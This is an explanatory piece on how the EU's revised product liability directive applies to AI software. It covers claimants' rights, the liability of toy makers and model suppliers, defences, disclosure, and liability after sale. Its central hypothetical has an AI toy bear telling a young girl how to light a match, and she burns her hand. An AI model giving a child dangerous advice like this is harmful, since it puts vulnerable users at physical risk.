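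The revised directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or a remote server. People can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for property damage, and for the loss of data not used for professional purposes. They have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect given who will use it, so a toy bear for four-year-olds has to meet a higher standard than a chatbot for adults.

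Suppose a girl burns her hand after a toy bear tells her how to light a match. The toy company is liable if the bear was defective, for instance because it had no working filter for dangerous advice. If the toy company is outside the EU, the family can also claim against the importer. The model's supplier is liable too if the model was a defective component that made the bear defective. The family could then claim the full amount from either company, and the two would have to settle their shares between themselves. A contract between them can set those shares but can't take away the family's claim.

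The supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the toy's design or in the toy company's instructions. It could point out that it sold a general-purpose model, warned that the model needed extra filters for children, and left the toy company to add them. This defence would be convincing if the toy company had ignored the warning, but much weaker if the supplier had advertised the model as safe for children or if unsuitable output regularly got past a reasonable filter.

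Both companies might also argue that the girl's injury came from information, which is not a product under the directive. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. But the family's complaint would be about the toy's lack of a safeguard rather than about a text, and a toy company chooses how its bear responds to a child. The family has the better argument, though the Court has not yet decided a case like this.

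A family can't examine a model on a company's servers, but if the family makes a plausible case, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume the product was defective if a defendant refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A breach of toy safety law could easily qualify. A supplier's failure to assess systemic risks would help the family less, since that duty concerns large-scale harm.

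A product company can remain liable after the sale. If the toy company authorised its supplier to replace the model on the supplier's server, and the new version gives worse advice, the company can't avoid liability by showing that the bear was safe when sold. It can also be liable for failing to provide safety updates. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification, which can be a software update, starts a new period, so a carmaker that keeps updating its assistant could remain liable for it well beyond the car's tenth year.
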